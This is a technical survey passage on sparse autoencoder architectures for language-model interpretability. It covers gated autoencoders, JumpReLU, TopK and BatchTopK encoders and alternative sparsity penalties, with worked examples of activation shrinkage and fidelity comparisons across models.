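### The same encoder as a single layer

Because both paths use the same row, one number determines both whether the gate opens and how large the output is. Multiplying the condition πᵢ > 0 by sᵢ and adding βᵢ to both sides turns it into a condition on zᵢ:

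zᵢ > θᵢ, where θᵢ = βᵢ − sᵢbᵢ

A trained gated encoder is therefore a linear layer followed by a JumpReLU with threshold θᵢ, which is 0.5 in the example above. If θᵢ is negative, the magnitude path's ReLU sets the effective threshold at zero.

The extra parameters in this form are useful even apart from the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in which a feature is present half the time. When it is present, the activation along the encoder direction averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features produces an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the latent would fire on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces that to about 16%, and the latent still fires on about 98% of the inputs with the feature.

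An ordinary ReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Doubling that output gives the right answer for an input of 2, but turns 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. A JumpReLU with the same threshold returns all three values unchanged. The authors had not tested the example empirically and did not claim that a threshold of 1 was optimal.

### Shrinkage after training

On Pythia-2.8B, the relative reconstruction bias γ was between 0.985 and 1.012 for every gated autoencoder in the published tables. For the attention output of layer 12, γ was 0.987 to 0.998 for gated autoencoders, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for L1 autoencoders. On Gemma-7B, γ differed from 1 by more than 5% for six gated autoencoders, all of them on the residual stream and with an L0 above 95. The worst had a γ of 2.56, although 85% of its latents were alive, so widespread latent death can't explain the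 bias.

The design almost guarantees a γ near 1, because only the squared error of the actual reconstruction trains the scales and biases of the magnitude path. The result confirms that the loss works as intended, but individual magnitudes could still be wrong.

Synthetic data allows a more direct check because the true feature strengths are known. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* used 128 directions along which a feature could be positive or negative, and gave an ordinary gated autoencoder 256 latents so that it could use two per direction. The best multiplier for correcting its estimates averaged 1.02 on the positive side and 1.04 on the negative side. For an L1 autoencoder with signed soft thresholding and similar sparsity, the multipliers were 1.24 and 1.26. Gating therefore removed most of the bias, at least in data built to match the autoencoder's assumptions.

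### Fidelity at equal compute

To allow for the extra training cost, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents. Most gated autoencoders had 131,072 latents and most L1 autoencoders 196,608. Some closely matched pairs from their results are:

| Site | L1: loss recovered | L1: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 97.2% | 27.8 | 97.1% | 12.3 |
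| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 20 | 87.2% | 56.8 | 87.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 92.5% | 97.3 | 92.7% | 55.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 12 | 72.8% | 75.0 | 73.1% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 78.4% | 79.8 | 78.4% | 38.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 4 | 99.3% | 79.1 | 99.4% | 49.0 |

The saving ranges from about 40% to over 60% in these pairs. The paper's main text reports an improvement at every site, but an appendix notes one exception among the MLP and residual-stream sites of Gemma-7B. The advantage was even larger in an equal-width comparison on the one-layer model GELU-1L.

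Correcting the magnitudes explains only a small part of the gain, as the rescale-and-shift control showed. When the authors replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, gated decoders had a small advantage over L1 decoders at most sparsity levels. The gated encoder also seemed to come closer to matching gradient pursuit than the L1 encoder did, so some of the gain probably comes from better encoding.

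### Which parts matter

The authors then altered the design in three ways and retrained on GELU-1L:

- **Unfreezing the decoder** in the auxiliary term reduced fidelity at a given L0. This supports the argument for keeping the penalty away from the decoder.
- **Removing the separate scale**, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, caused a slight drop.
- **Giving each path its own encoder matrix** also made performance slightly worse, despite the additional parameters.

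Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that every key part was necessary for strong performance. That seems too strong for the scale, which they describe as helpful but not critical, and the experiment covers only one small model. The result for untied encoders is still useful because it suggests that detection and estimation can share a direction without much loss.

### Human ratings

Higher fidelity would not be worthwhile if the latents became harder to understand. Five people rated latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated latents from Gemma-7B, covering 342 latents in total, drawn at random from gated and L1 autoencoders. The raters were paper authors or colleagues with experience of the task. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from, and judged whether each latent had an explanation, especially for its strongest activations.

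With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the two kinds of latent are comparable and the study does not establish that gated ones are better. The difference was 0.40 for MLP outputs (p = 0.003) and almost zero for attention outputs, while gated latents scored slightly lower for the residual stream. The MLP result is tentative and needs follow-up, because the study compared three sites and nobody had predicted that MLP outputs would stand out.

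The ratings reveal little about shrinkage itself, since the raters were mainly judging what the latents had learned to detect.

### What the penalty still influences

The L1 penalty still affects which latents fire. If a feature is too weak for the gate's shrunken estimate to stay above zero, it disappears entirely, as in the traced example. The gate may also open for irrelevant latents, just as the lasso can admit irrelevant predictors, because the gate's auxiliary reconstruction has the same kind of shortfall. The magnitude path would then assign an unpenalised value to a latent that should not have fired.

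The penalty also affects the shared encoder rows. Its gradient changes wᵢ, and the magnitude path uses the same wᵢ to compute the latent's magnitude. A scale and a bias can correct the row's length and offset, but not a poor direction. The penalty affects the decoder less, but still has some influence because the decoder learns to reconstruct activations from whichever latents the gates select.

### Signed latents

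An ordinary latent can't be negative, so a gated autoencoder needs two latents to represent opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, from May 2026, gives each gate two thresholds. The latent is positive when the gate's value is above the upper threshold, negative when it is below the lower one, and zero in between. The penalty applies only to how far the gate's value lies beyond a threshold, not to the magnitude path. This version also uses the decoder directions for encoding and blocks the penalty's gradient from changing them directly.

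With 64 active latents, 16,384 signed latents explained about as much variance as 32,768 ordinary gated ones at three sites in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The share of variance explained differed by between −0.008 and +0.022. The signed version also had far fewer dead latents. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, 74% of the ordinary gated latents were dead, compared with well under 1% of the signed ones. In one case, on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, a full-width version often collapsed once its thresholds began to train. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this.

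Signed latents reduced the number of latents, but their two sides were rarely meaningful opposites. Two language models judged the positive and negative sides of 150 signed latents without being told where the examples came from. Of the 135 with a consensus judgment, only 2 had coherently opposed sides. About 64% paired unrelated things, much the same as for random pairings. Pushing a signed latent up and down usually had opposite effects on the model's next-token predictions, so the two sides can function as opposites in the model even when a reader wouldn't describe them that way.

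Calibration is also less clear on real activations than on synthetic data. For each latent, the authors fitted a slope that should be 1 if the latent's scale is right, but typical values were about 2 to 3. They attribute this to how the gate selects latents, not to L1 shrinkage. This is plausible because a converged magnitude path should already have made any rescaling that would improve reconstruction. Still, removing the penalty from the magnitudes does not correct every measure of their scale.

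### Current use

Gated autoencoders are still used, both as a baseline for newer designs and as a practical tool. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes them as a common baseline in recent work. Outside language-model research, *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) used the design to generate radiology reports from interpretable image features. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (June 2026) applied it to image networks. That version kept the shared encoder directions but used an auxiliary path that trains only a subset of the inactive latents.

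## JumpReLU and TopK: sparsity without a charge on magnitude

A gated autoencoder still needs an L1 penalty and a second run of the decoder to train its gates. In June and July 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published two designs with no L1 penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each token. JumpReLU keeps every value above a learned threshold, and its penalty depends on the number of active latents, regardless of their size. Both designs pass the surviving values to the decoder unchanged.

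### One token, five latents

A pre-activation is the value an encoder computes for a latent before applying the activation function. Suppose five latents have the pre-activations below on one token. The features of A, B and C are present at exactly these strengths, while D's 0.4 is interference from other features.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
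| Pre-activation | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary ReLU lets D fire. Lowering every bias by 0.5, to keep interference of this size out of all five latents, silences D but leaves C with a sixth of its strength. JumpReLU avoids this tradeoff with a separate threshold θ for each latent:

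JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold decides whether the latent fires, and the bias is free to make the magnitude as accurate as possible.

TopK with k = 3 would give the same output as JumpReLU here, because three features happen to be present. With k = 2 it would drop C, and with k = 4 it would also keep D. TopK selects features by the order of their values, so if D's interference were 0.7, it could not keep C without also keeping D. JumpReLU could keep only C by giving D a higher threshold.

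### Earlier thresholded encoders

The activation function is older than its use on language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, noticed that autoencoders for images tended to learn large negative biases, which they attributed to each hidden unit having to both detect a feature and estimate its strength. Their function, TRec, has the same form as JumpReLU. They fixed the threshold at 1.0 for every unit in most experiments and trained on squared error alone. They removed the threshold at test time because they wanted features for classifying images and thought sparsity was useful only during learning.

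The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper by Erichson, Yao and Mahoney on defending networks against adversarial attacks. *ProLU: A Nonlinearity for Sparse Autoencoders* (Taggart, April 2024) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders for language models, with learned thresholds. A ProLU latent with pre-activation m and bias b outputs m if both m and m + b are positive, so −b acts as the threshold when b is negative. Taggart proposed this because a ReLU latent with a nonzero bias can have the right magnitude at only one feature strength.

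The output doesn't change when b changes slightly, so b has no useful gradient. Taggart tried two artificial gradients instead. One treats b as the bias of an ordinary ReLU, and the other multiplies that gradient by m. Both versions gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity than ReLU autoencoders, but Taggart was unsure why. The latents may have shrunk less, or the artificial gradients may have pointed more towards a low L0 than the true gradient of the L1 loss does.

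ProLU doesn't remove shrinkage by itself, because Taggart kept the L1 penalty and the encoder can still lower activation magnitudes by scaling down its weights.

### A gradient for the threshold

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a direct penalty on the number of active latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

On any single token, this loss is flat in the threshold. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing unless the pre-activation lies between the two, and if it does, the loss jumps. The average over all tokens behaves differently. Among many tokens, some pre-activations do lie in that narrow gap, and the higher the threshold rises, the more of them it cuts off. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with θ, and its gradient is

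∂E[loss]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂)

Here πᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of πᵢ at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small increase in θᵢ would affect. On each of those tokens the latent switches off. This saves λ, which accounts for the second term in the brackets. It also removes a contribution of length θᵢ from the reconstruction, and the first term is the average rise in squared error that results. (The formula is exact if x̂ includes half of that contribution, a convention for latents that sit exactly on the threshold.)

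Gradient descent raises the threshold when switching the latent off would add less than λ to the reconstruction error, and lowers it when switching the latent off would add more. If every activation near the threshold is genuine and the decoder directions are perpendicular, losing a contribution of length θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 0.25, it settles at 0.5, the value in the table. An L1 penalty would need λ = 1 to exclude the same values, and it would also subtract 0.5 from every latent that stayed active.

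False activations push the threshold θ higher. Where a feature is absent, switching its latent off lowers the error by θ² instead of raising it. If a share q of the activations at the threshold are genuine, switching them all off raises the error by an average of (2q − 1)θ² per activation. At θ = 1 and λ = 0.25, this increase equals the sparsity penalty removed if q is 62.5%. If q is lower, the threshold keeps rising.

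### The straight-through estimator

Training has to estimate this gradient from a batch of tokens, and almost no pre-activation in a batch equals θᵢ exactly. Statisticians have the same problem when they estimate a probability density from a sample. Their standard solution, kernel density estimation, counts the observations within a small window around the point of interest and divides by the window's width, which they call the bandwidth. Applied to the threshold, the method gives

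(1/(Nε)) × Σ (Iᵢ − λ)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, ε is the bandwidth, and the sum includes only tokens whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of θᵢ.

Ordinary training software can compute this sum with a straight-through estimator, a rule that substitutes an invented slope where the true one is zero or undefined. The network still computes its output with the real, discontinuous function. Within the window, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the slope of the active-latent count with respect to θᵢ to −1/ε and the slope of the latent's output to −θᵢ/ε. The squared error has a slope of −2dᵢ·(x − x̂) with respect to that output. Multiplying this by the output's slope gives Iᵢ/ε, and the penalty contributes −λ/ε, so the total matches the sum above.

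A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside the window, while a wide one biases it by including tokens too far from the threshold to represent what happens there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used ε = 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1. Suppose a latent has a positive pre-activation on 1% of tokens, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. In their batches of 4,096 tokens, the window would contain less than one token on average, so this latent's threshold would get no signal from most batches. They also tried giving more weight to tokens nearer the threshold, for example with a Gaussian curve, and got similar results.

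The window is the main difference from ProLU's invented gradients. ProLU's gradients are nonzero whenever a latent is active, even if its pre-activation is too far above the threshold for a small change in the threshold to switch the latent off.

### Where the penalty acts

L0 does not depend on how strongly an active latent fires. For one latent above its threshold, the loss is

(a − g)² + λ

and it is lowest at a = g, so the magnitude loses nothing.

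The penalty could still affect the encoder indirectly, because larger encoder weights push more pre-activations over their thresholds, which raises the average L0. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues' code sets the slope of L0 with respect to the pre-activations to zero, so the penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds. Reconstruction error alone trains the encoder weights, the biases and the decoder. By the argument that gave γ for L1 autoencoders, γ should then equal 1 at full convergence. Anthropic trains JumpReLU autoencoders with a different penalty, based on the tanh function.

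Penalizing L0 also closes the scale loophole, because shrinking the magnitudes and thresholds while lengthening the decoder directions does not change L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the decoder directions at length 1 for most of their work but later found that dropping this constraint did not affect the tradeoff between fidelity and sparsity.

JumpReLU and TopK do not guarantee correct magnitudes. As in a refit, an active latent's activation can include part of the contribution of a similar feature whose own latent stays below its threshold. Zhu and colleagues also derive both encoders as a single step of an iterative search, as they do the ReLU encoder, but with an L0 penalty. Both are therefore still approximations when directions overlap.

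### TopK

TopK controls L0 without any penalty. The encoder that OpenAI's researchers describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* is

f = TopK(W(x − c))

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey on k-sparse autoencoders. The main loss is the squared error, and the researchers add a small term that revives dead latents. On each token, the main loss sends gradients only through the k selected latents. Nothing pushes their magnitudes down, and the refit accordingly found no systematic shrinkage.

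TopK lets the researcher set L0 directly, which removes the search for a suitable λ. But every token then gets exactly k latents, however much or little it contains. The OpenAI team called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

A TopK autoencoder also works poorly when k is much larger than it was in training. When the team allowed more latents at test time, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. Values that rank below the cut-off on a token are not used in the reconstruction during training, so training doesn't calibrate them. Adding a second loss with four times as many latents, at an eighth of the weight, fixed the problem but made the autoencoder slightly worse at the original k.

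### BatchTopK and its threshold at inference

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a method that fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. Suppose the token in the table shares a batch with a simpler one whose pre-activations are 0.9, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.8. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. TopK would have dropped C from the first token and kept the 0.2 in the second.

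On GPT-2 small, a BatchTopK autoencoder activated one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, where the activation vector contains little information.

This rule makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, gives this as the reason for using a fixed threshold at inference. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of several batches. The autoencoder then runs as a JumpReLU with that threshold for every latent, whereas an autoencoder trained with JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each.

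*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK throughout, calls the thresholded form equivalent, but switching from batch selection to thresholds can reduce fidelity. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured the difference in cross-layer transcoders, the networks used to build Anthropic's attribution graphs. BatchTopK left 26.98% of the variance unexplained with batch selection and 29.04% with thresholds. The average number of active latents also fell from 360 to 289, which probably explains part of the loss.

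Ordinary TopK autoencoders can also use a threshold. In OpenAI's experiments, a fixed threshold did as well as TopK when it activated no more latents than in training, but worse when it activated more.

### Fidelity comparisons from 2024

The OpenAI team compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and gated autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and the results were qualitatively similar on both models. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as the gated design. When the team spliced reconstructions from autoencoders with 131,072 latents into GPT-2 small, TopK raised the language model's loss the least. Its lead over ReLU grew with autoencoder size.

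The OpenAI team found that, to reach a given L0, it was sometimes better to train a ReLU autoencoder with a light L1 penalty and then discard its weaker activations, using TopK or a fixed threshold, than to train with a heavier penalty. This suggests that some of the damage from L1 training comes from which latents it selects, in addition to shrinking their activations.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders on three parts of Gemma 2 9B at each of three layers. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU raised the language model's loss by less than the gated design did, and it was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. Across 405 ratings, five people judged the latents of the three designs similarly interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement",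 partly because it takes less compute to train, since it needs neither TopK's partial sort nor the gated design's second decoder run. They published results for only one language model but report that preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results.

Bussmann and colleagues added BatchTopK at the end of the year, with average L0 values of 16, 32 and 64:

| Model | BatchTopK against TopK | BatchTopK against JumpReLU |
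|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Lower squared error and smaller rise in loss | Lower squared error and smaller rise in loss |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lower squared error and smaller rise in loss | Lower squared error at every L0, but a smaller rise in loss only at an L0 of 16 |

They trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in the Gemma 2 9B experiments. This could matter for JumpReLU, because only the few tokens with pre-activations near a threshold contribute to training it, but the paper doesn't test longer training.

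BatchTopK lets the researcher choose L0 without a long search, which Bussmann and colleagues see as its main practical advantage over JumpReLU. The advantage is smaller than they suggest, because *Jumping Ahead* had already replaced λ × L0 with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target L0, and the trained autoencoders ended close to their targets. As written, that penalty applies to each token separately, so it also discourages the variation in L0 between tokens that BatchTopK is meant to allow.

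### Comparisons since 2025

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares seven types of autoencoder trained with the same software on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and the gated design, while ReLU with an L1 penalty had the worst. The order of TopK and JumpReLU depends on L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) compares released autoencoders from SAEBench and reports a slightly lower error for TopK at an L0 of about 40, but a lower error for JumpReLU at about 640.

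Experiments on synthetic data have led to a similar conclusion. *SynthSAEBench* tested autoencoders with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features, using L0 values between 15 and 45 and five training runs per setting, and found JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly equivalent. In Bal's small synthetic model, TopK had a lower error than an L1 autoencoder at every L0 tested, and about a tenth of the error at L0 values of 9 to 13.

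The differences are larger in less standard settings, where the details of training may matter more than the choice of activation function. In the cross-layer transcoders of *Cross-Layer TopK*, JumpReLU left 32.17% of the variance unexplained with 452 active latents, while a version that applied TopK to each layer left 27.64% with 360. Many of the JumpReLU latents were dead. *WriteSAE* (2026) applied autoencoders to the recurrent state of a Qwen model, the memory it updates from token to token. JumpReLU and BatchTopK both trained stably, but three versions of the gated design failed. In one, every latent had stopped firing by the end of the first pass through the data.

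The gap between the gated design and the newer ones is hard to measure precisely. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the gated and TopK studies differed in how they matched the number of latents, measured fidelity and dealt with dead latents. Still, in both large 2024 comparisons and SAEBench, L1-trained ReLU or gated autoencoders scored worse than at least one of the newer designs on some measure of fidelity, so the advantage of TopK and JumpReLU is not limited to a single laboratory's setup.

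Passing values through unchanged isn't necessarily the best rule either. Yin and colleagues replaced the activation function of trained autoencoders with a flexible curve, shared by all latents, that adds only 20 parameters. They then fine-tuned each whole autoencoder at the same L0. Reconstruction improved for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. For the ReLU autoencoders, a control with a frozen curve showed that most of the gain came from the curve itself. The curve may have restored magnitudes that L1 had shrunk, but the control doesn't isolate that effect. JumpReLU and TopK have no L1 shrinkage to undo, so their improvement must have other causes.

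Better fidelity also doesn't ensure more useful latents. In SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders, which combine BatchTopK with a requirement that the first latents in the dictionary reconstruct the input on their own, scored best at separating concepts. Their fidelity was slightly worse than plain BatchTopK's. *SynthSAEBench* found the same pattern on data with known features.

### What open releases use

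Google has used JumpReLU for both of its large public collections of sparse autoencoders. The first, Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), has more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They call JumpReLU a "slight Pareto improvement" over the alternatives, meaning slightly better fidelity at the same sparsity. They also value being able to change the penalty. Their penalty aims for a target L0, and a second term discourages latents from firing too often. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also included a version of the Matryoshka loss.

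OpenAI released TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small in 2024. The SAEBench collection includes more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focused on JumpReLU and BatchTopK as representative designs to compare with random baselines, because of their popularity and their results on SAEBench.

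## Sparsity penalties that stop charging for large activations

JumpReLU and TopK avoid shrinkage by changing how the encoder selects latents. Another approach keeps the ReLU encoder but uses a penalty that rises steeply for weak activations and levels off for strong ones, as SCAD and MCP do in regression. Such penalties shrink strong activations much less than L1 does, but they make training less reliable. Anthropic tried a tanh penalty in early 2024 and set it aside because the latents were hard to interpret. A year later, it used a tanh penalty again, this time with JumpReLU.

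### Shrinkage depends on the slope

Let P(a) be the penalty on a latent with magnitude a, so that L1 is P(a) = a. For a single active latent with true strength g, the loss is

(a − g)² + λP(a)

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

g − a = (λ/2) × P′(a)

Here P′(a) is the slope of the penalty at the solution. The height of the penalty affects whether it is worth keeping the latent active, but only the slope affects how much the latent shrinks. With λ = 1, the shrinkage is:

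| Penalty | Slope | Shrinkage at a = 1 | Shrinkage at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, a | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root, √a | 1/(2√a) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Logarithm, log(1 + a) | 1/(1 + a) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| tanh(a) | 1 − tanh²(a) | 0.21 | about 0 |

An L0 penalty is the extreme case, since its slope is zero for every active latent.

When several latents are active, the earlier formula still holds with the list of slopes in place of the list of ones:

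a = a* − (λ/2)G⁻¹P′(a)

A strong latent's activation can therefore change even where its own penalty is flat. Suppose a strong latent with a penalty slope of 0 has a cosine of 0.5 with a weak latent whose slope is still close to 1. With λ = 1, the weak latent's activation falls by about 0.67, and the strong one's rises by about 0.33 because it takes over part of the weak one's contribution. Under L1, both would fall by 0.33.

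The formula for the relative reconstruction bias γ changes similarly, with the average sum of a × P′(a) replacing the average sum of magnitudes S. Under L1, a latent adds its whole magnitude to this new sum, but under the tanh penalty in the table it adds at most 0.45, and strong latents add almost nothing.

### Why training becomes harder

As in regression, a penalty that flattens out can give the loss several local minima, and gradient descent can settle in the wrong one.

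With a square-root penalty, λ = 1 and a feature of strength 1, the loss is lowest at a magnitude of 0.70, where it equals 0.93. It has another local minimum at zero, where it equals 1, and a local maximum between the two at 0.07. A latent that starts below 0.07 shrinks to zero during training, although the loss would be lower at 0.70. Because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, the local minimum there exists for every feature, however strong. L1 has only one minimum in this example, at 0.5.

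Once the latent's output on a token reaches zero, the ReLU passes no gradient back from that token. The latent can become active on that token again only if other tokens change its weights.

The tanh and logarithm penalties have a finite slope at zero, and with the settings in the table they don't create a trap for a single latent. A larger λ, a tanh that levels off sooner, or nearly parallel decoder directions can create a trap.

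### Anthropic's first tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic described autoencoders trained with the penalty

(A/B) × tanh(Ba)

The penalty's slope at zero is A, so a barely active latent gets the same push towards zero as under an L1 penalty with λ = A. The slope falls to half of that at a = 0.88/B and soon becomes negligible. The penalty on one activation never exceeds A/B.

These autoencoders recovered more of the language model's loss than L1 autoencoders at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of high-frequency latents, the most active of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B over a wide range did not help, nor did several small changes to the architecture.

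The team considered whether L1 is useful precisely because it penalises strong activations. In the simplest version of this theory, only the total downward push on a latent matters, so a heavy enough tanh penalty should also eliminate high-frequency latents. It didn't. The team had no other firm explanation, so they set the method aside and suggested Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning as a more promising direction.

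### Square roots and falling exponents

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tested the square root of each activation as a penalty, an idea they credit to Lucia Quirke. They trained autoencoders on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 400 million tokens. At most sparsity levels, the square root gave a lower language-model loss than L1 for the same number of active latents, but it did worse below an L0 of about 15. The norm ratio improved most clearly, as the slope rule predicts. The median activation was 0.43, compared with 0.28 under L1. The square-root autoencoders also had more latents that fired very rarely.

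Taking the fourth root instead made the results worse. Riggs and Brinkmann suggested adjusting the scale with a penalty such as √(0.1a), but this equals 0.32√a, so it would have the same effect as lowering λ. Unlike the square root, a tanh penalty has a separate parameter that sets where it levels off.

A more gradual approach starts with L1 and changes its shape during training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, call this p-annealing. Their penalty is

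λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + fₘᵖ)

The exponent p stays at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 37,000 training steps and then falls steadily to 0.2. In initial experiments, starting with a low exponent made training more likely to get stuck in local optima. The L1 penalty (p = 1) first brings the autoencoder near a good solution, and the later penalty adjusts it.

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they multiply λ at each step by

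(sum of f to the old p) / (sum of f to the new p)

with both sums taken over recent batches. This keeps the value of the penalty steady as p changes. It does not keep the shrinkage steady, because a × P′(a) is p times the penalty on a latent. If the rest of the autoencoder stayed the same, the shortfall measured by 1/γ − 1 would fall roughly in proportion to p, to about a fifth of its L1 level.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. Positions in these games have known properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, the researchers scored the latent that best predicted it, then averaged the scores into a measure called coverage. Annealed autoencoders consistently beat L1 ones on coverage and standard measures of fidelity. Their coverage was comparable to that of gated autoencoders, although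 the gated ones sometimes recovered more of the model's loss.

Annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. The paper reports γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello but does not specify which training method produced these values, so it is unclear how much shrinkage remained on Othello.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) later used p-annealing to train sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, and only about 73% of the latents stayed alive. Almost all latents stayed alive when they also required the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1. The combination explained more variance at most sparsity levels.

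This constraint also limits how a penalty can shrink a latent's activation. If the dot product is 1, a latent that is active alone has an activation equal to the feature's full strength plus a bias. Training can still subtract from the activation by lowering the bias, but it cannot scale the activation down.

### An approximate count of active latents

A penalty can also approximate L0 directly. Farrell, in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, used

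a / (a + ε)

which is zero for an inactive latent and close to 1 once a is much larger than ε. With ε = 0.2, the slope is 5 at zero, 0.14 at a magnitude of 1 and 0.002 at 10. A smaller ε is closer to a true count but confines the slope to a narrower range near zero. Reducing ε to 0.05 lowered the error very slightly and required more training.

Farrell added another term to prevent dead latents. It penalises any latent that fires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the shortfall. A single batch is too small to measure such low frequencies, so Farrell averaged them over many training steps.

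The autoencoders had 24,576 latents and read an early layer of GPT-2 small. Farrell compared them with an L1 autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had released:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.6 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| New loss, light penalty | 19.3 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| New loss, middle penalty | 13.8 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| New loss, heavy penalty | 9.3 | 0.00093 | 218 |

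The middle autoencoder used slightly fewer latents than the reference and had about 30% less error. Its sum of magnitudes was much higher than the reference's, which is consistent with less shrinkage.

The table does not show how much each term contributed, but in reply to a reader, Farrell reported trying them separately. The approximate count without the frequency term left at least half the latents dead and raised the error severalfold. The frequency term with an ordinary L1 penalty gave a similar error to the full method, but with about twice as many active latents. This second result gives the fairest comparison between the approximate count and L1, because both autoencoders used the frequency term to protect against dead latents.

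One of the new autoencoders had high-frequency latents too. Nine fired on more than 10% of tokens, including one that fired on 99%. Farrell also tried a tanh penalty, which was less effective than a/(a + ε) but produced no high-frequency latents. A tanh penalty therefore does not always cause the problem Anthropic had with it.

### Tanh returns with JumpReLU

In January 2025, Anthropic published a new training recipe that combined tanh with a JumpReLU encoder. The loss for one activation vector is

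‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + μ Σ max(θᵢ − πᵢ, 0)‖dᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is a latent's threshold and πᵢ is its pre-activation. The penalty multiplies each magnitude by the length of its decoder direction, so the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions to compensate. The last term gives inactive latents a small push towards their thresholds. Anthropic's formula uses fᵢ instead of πᵢ in this term, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which adopts the recipe, uses πᵢ. Only the version with πᵢ moves an inactive latent's encoder towards firing.

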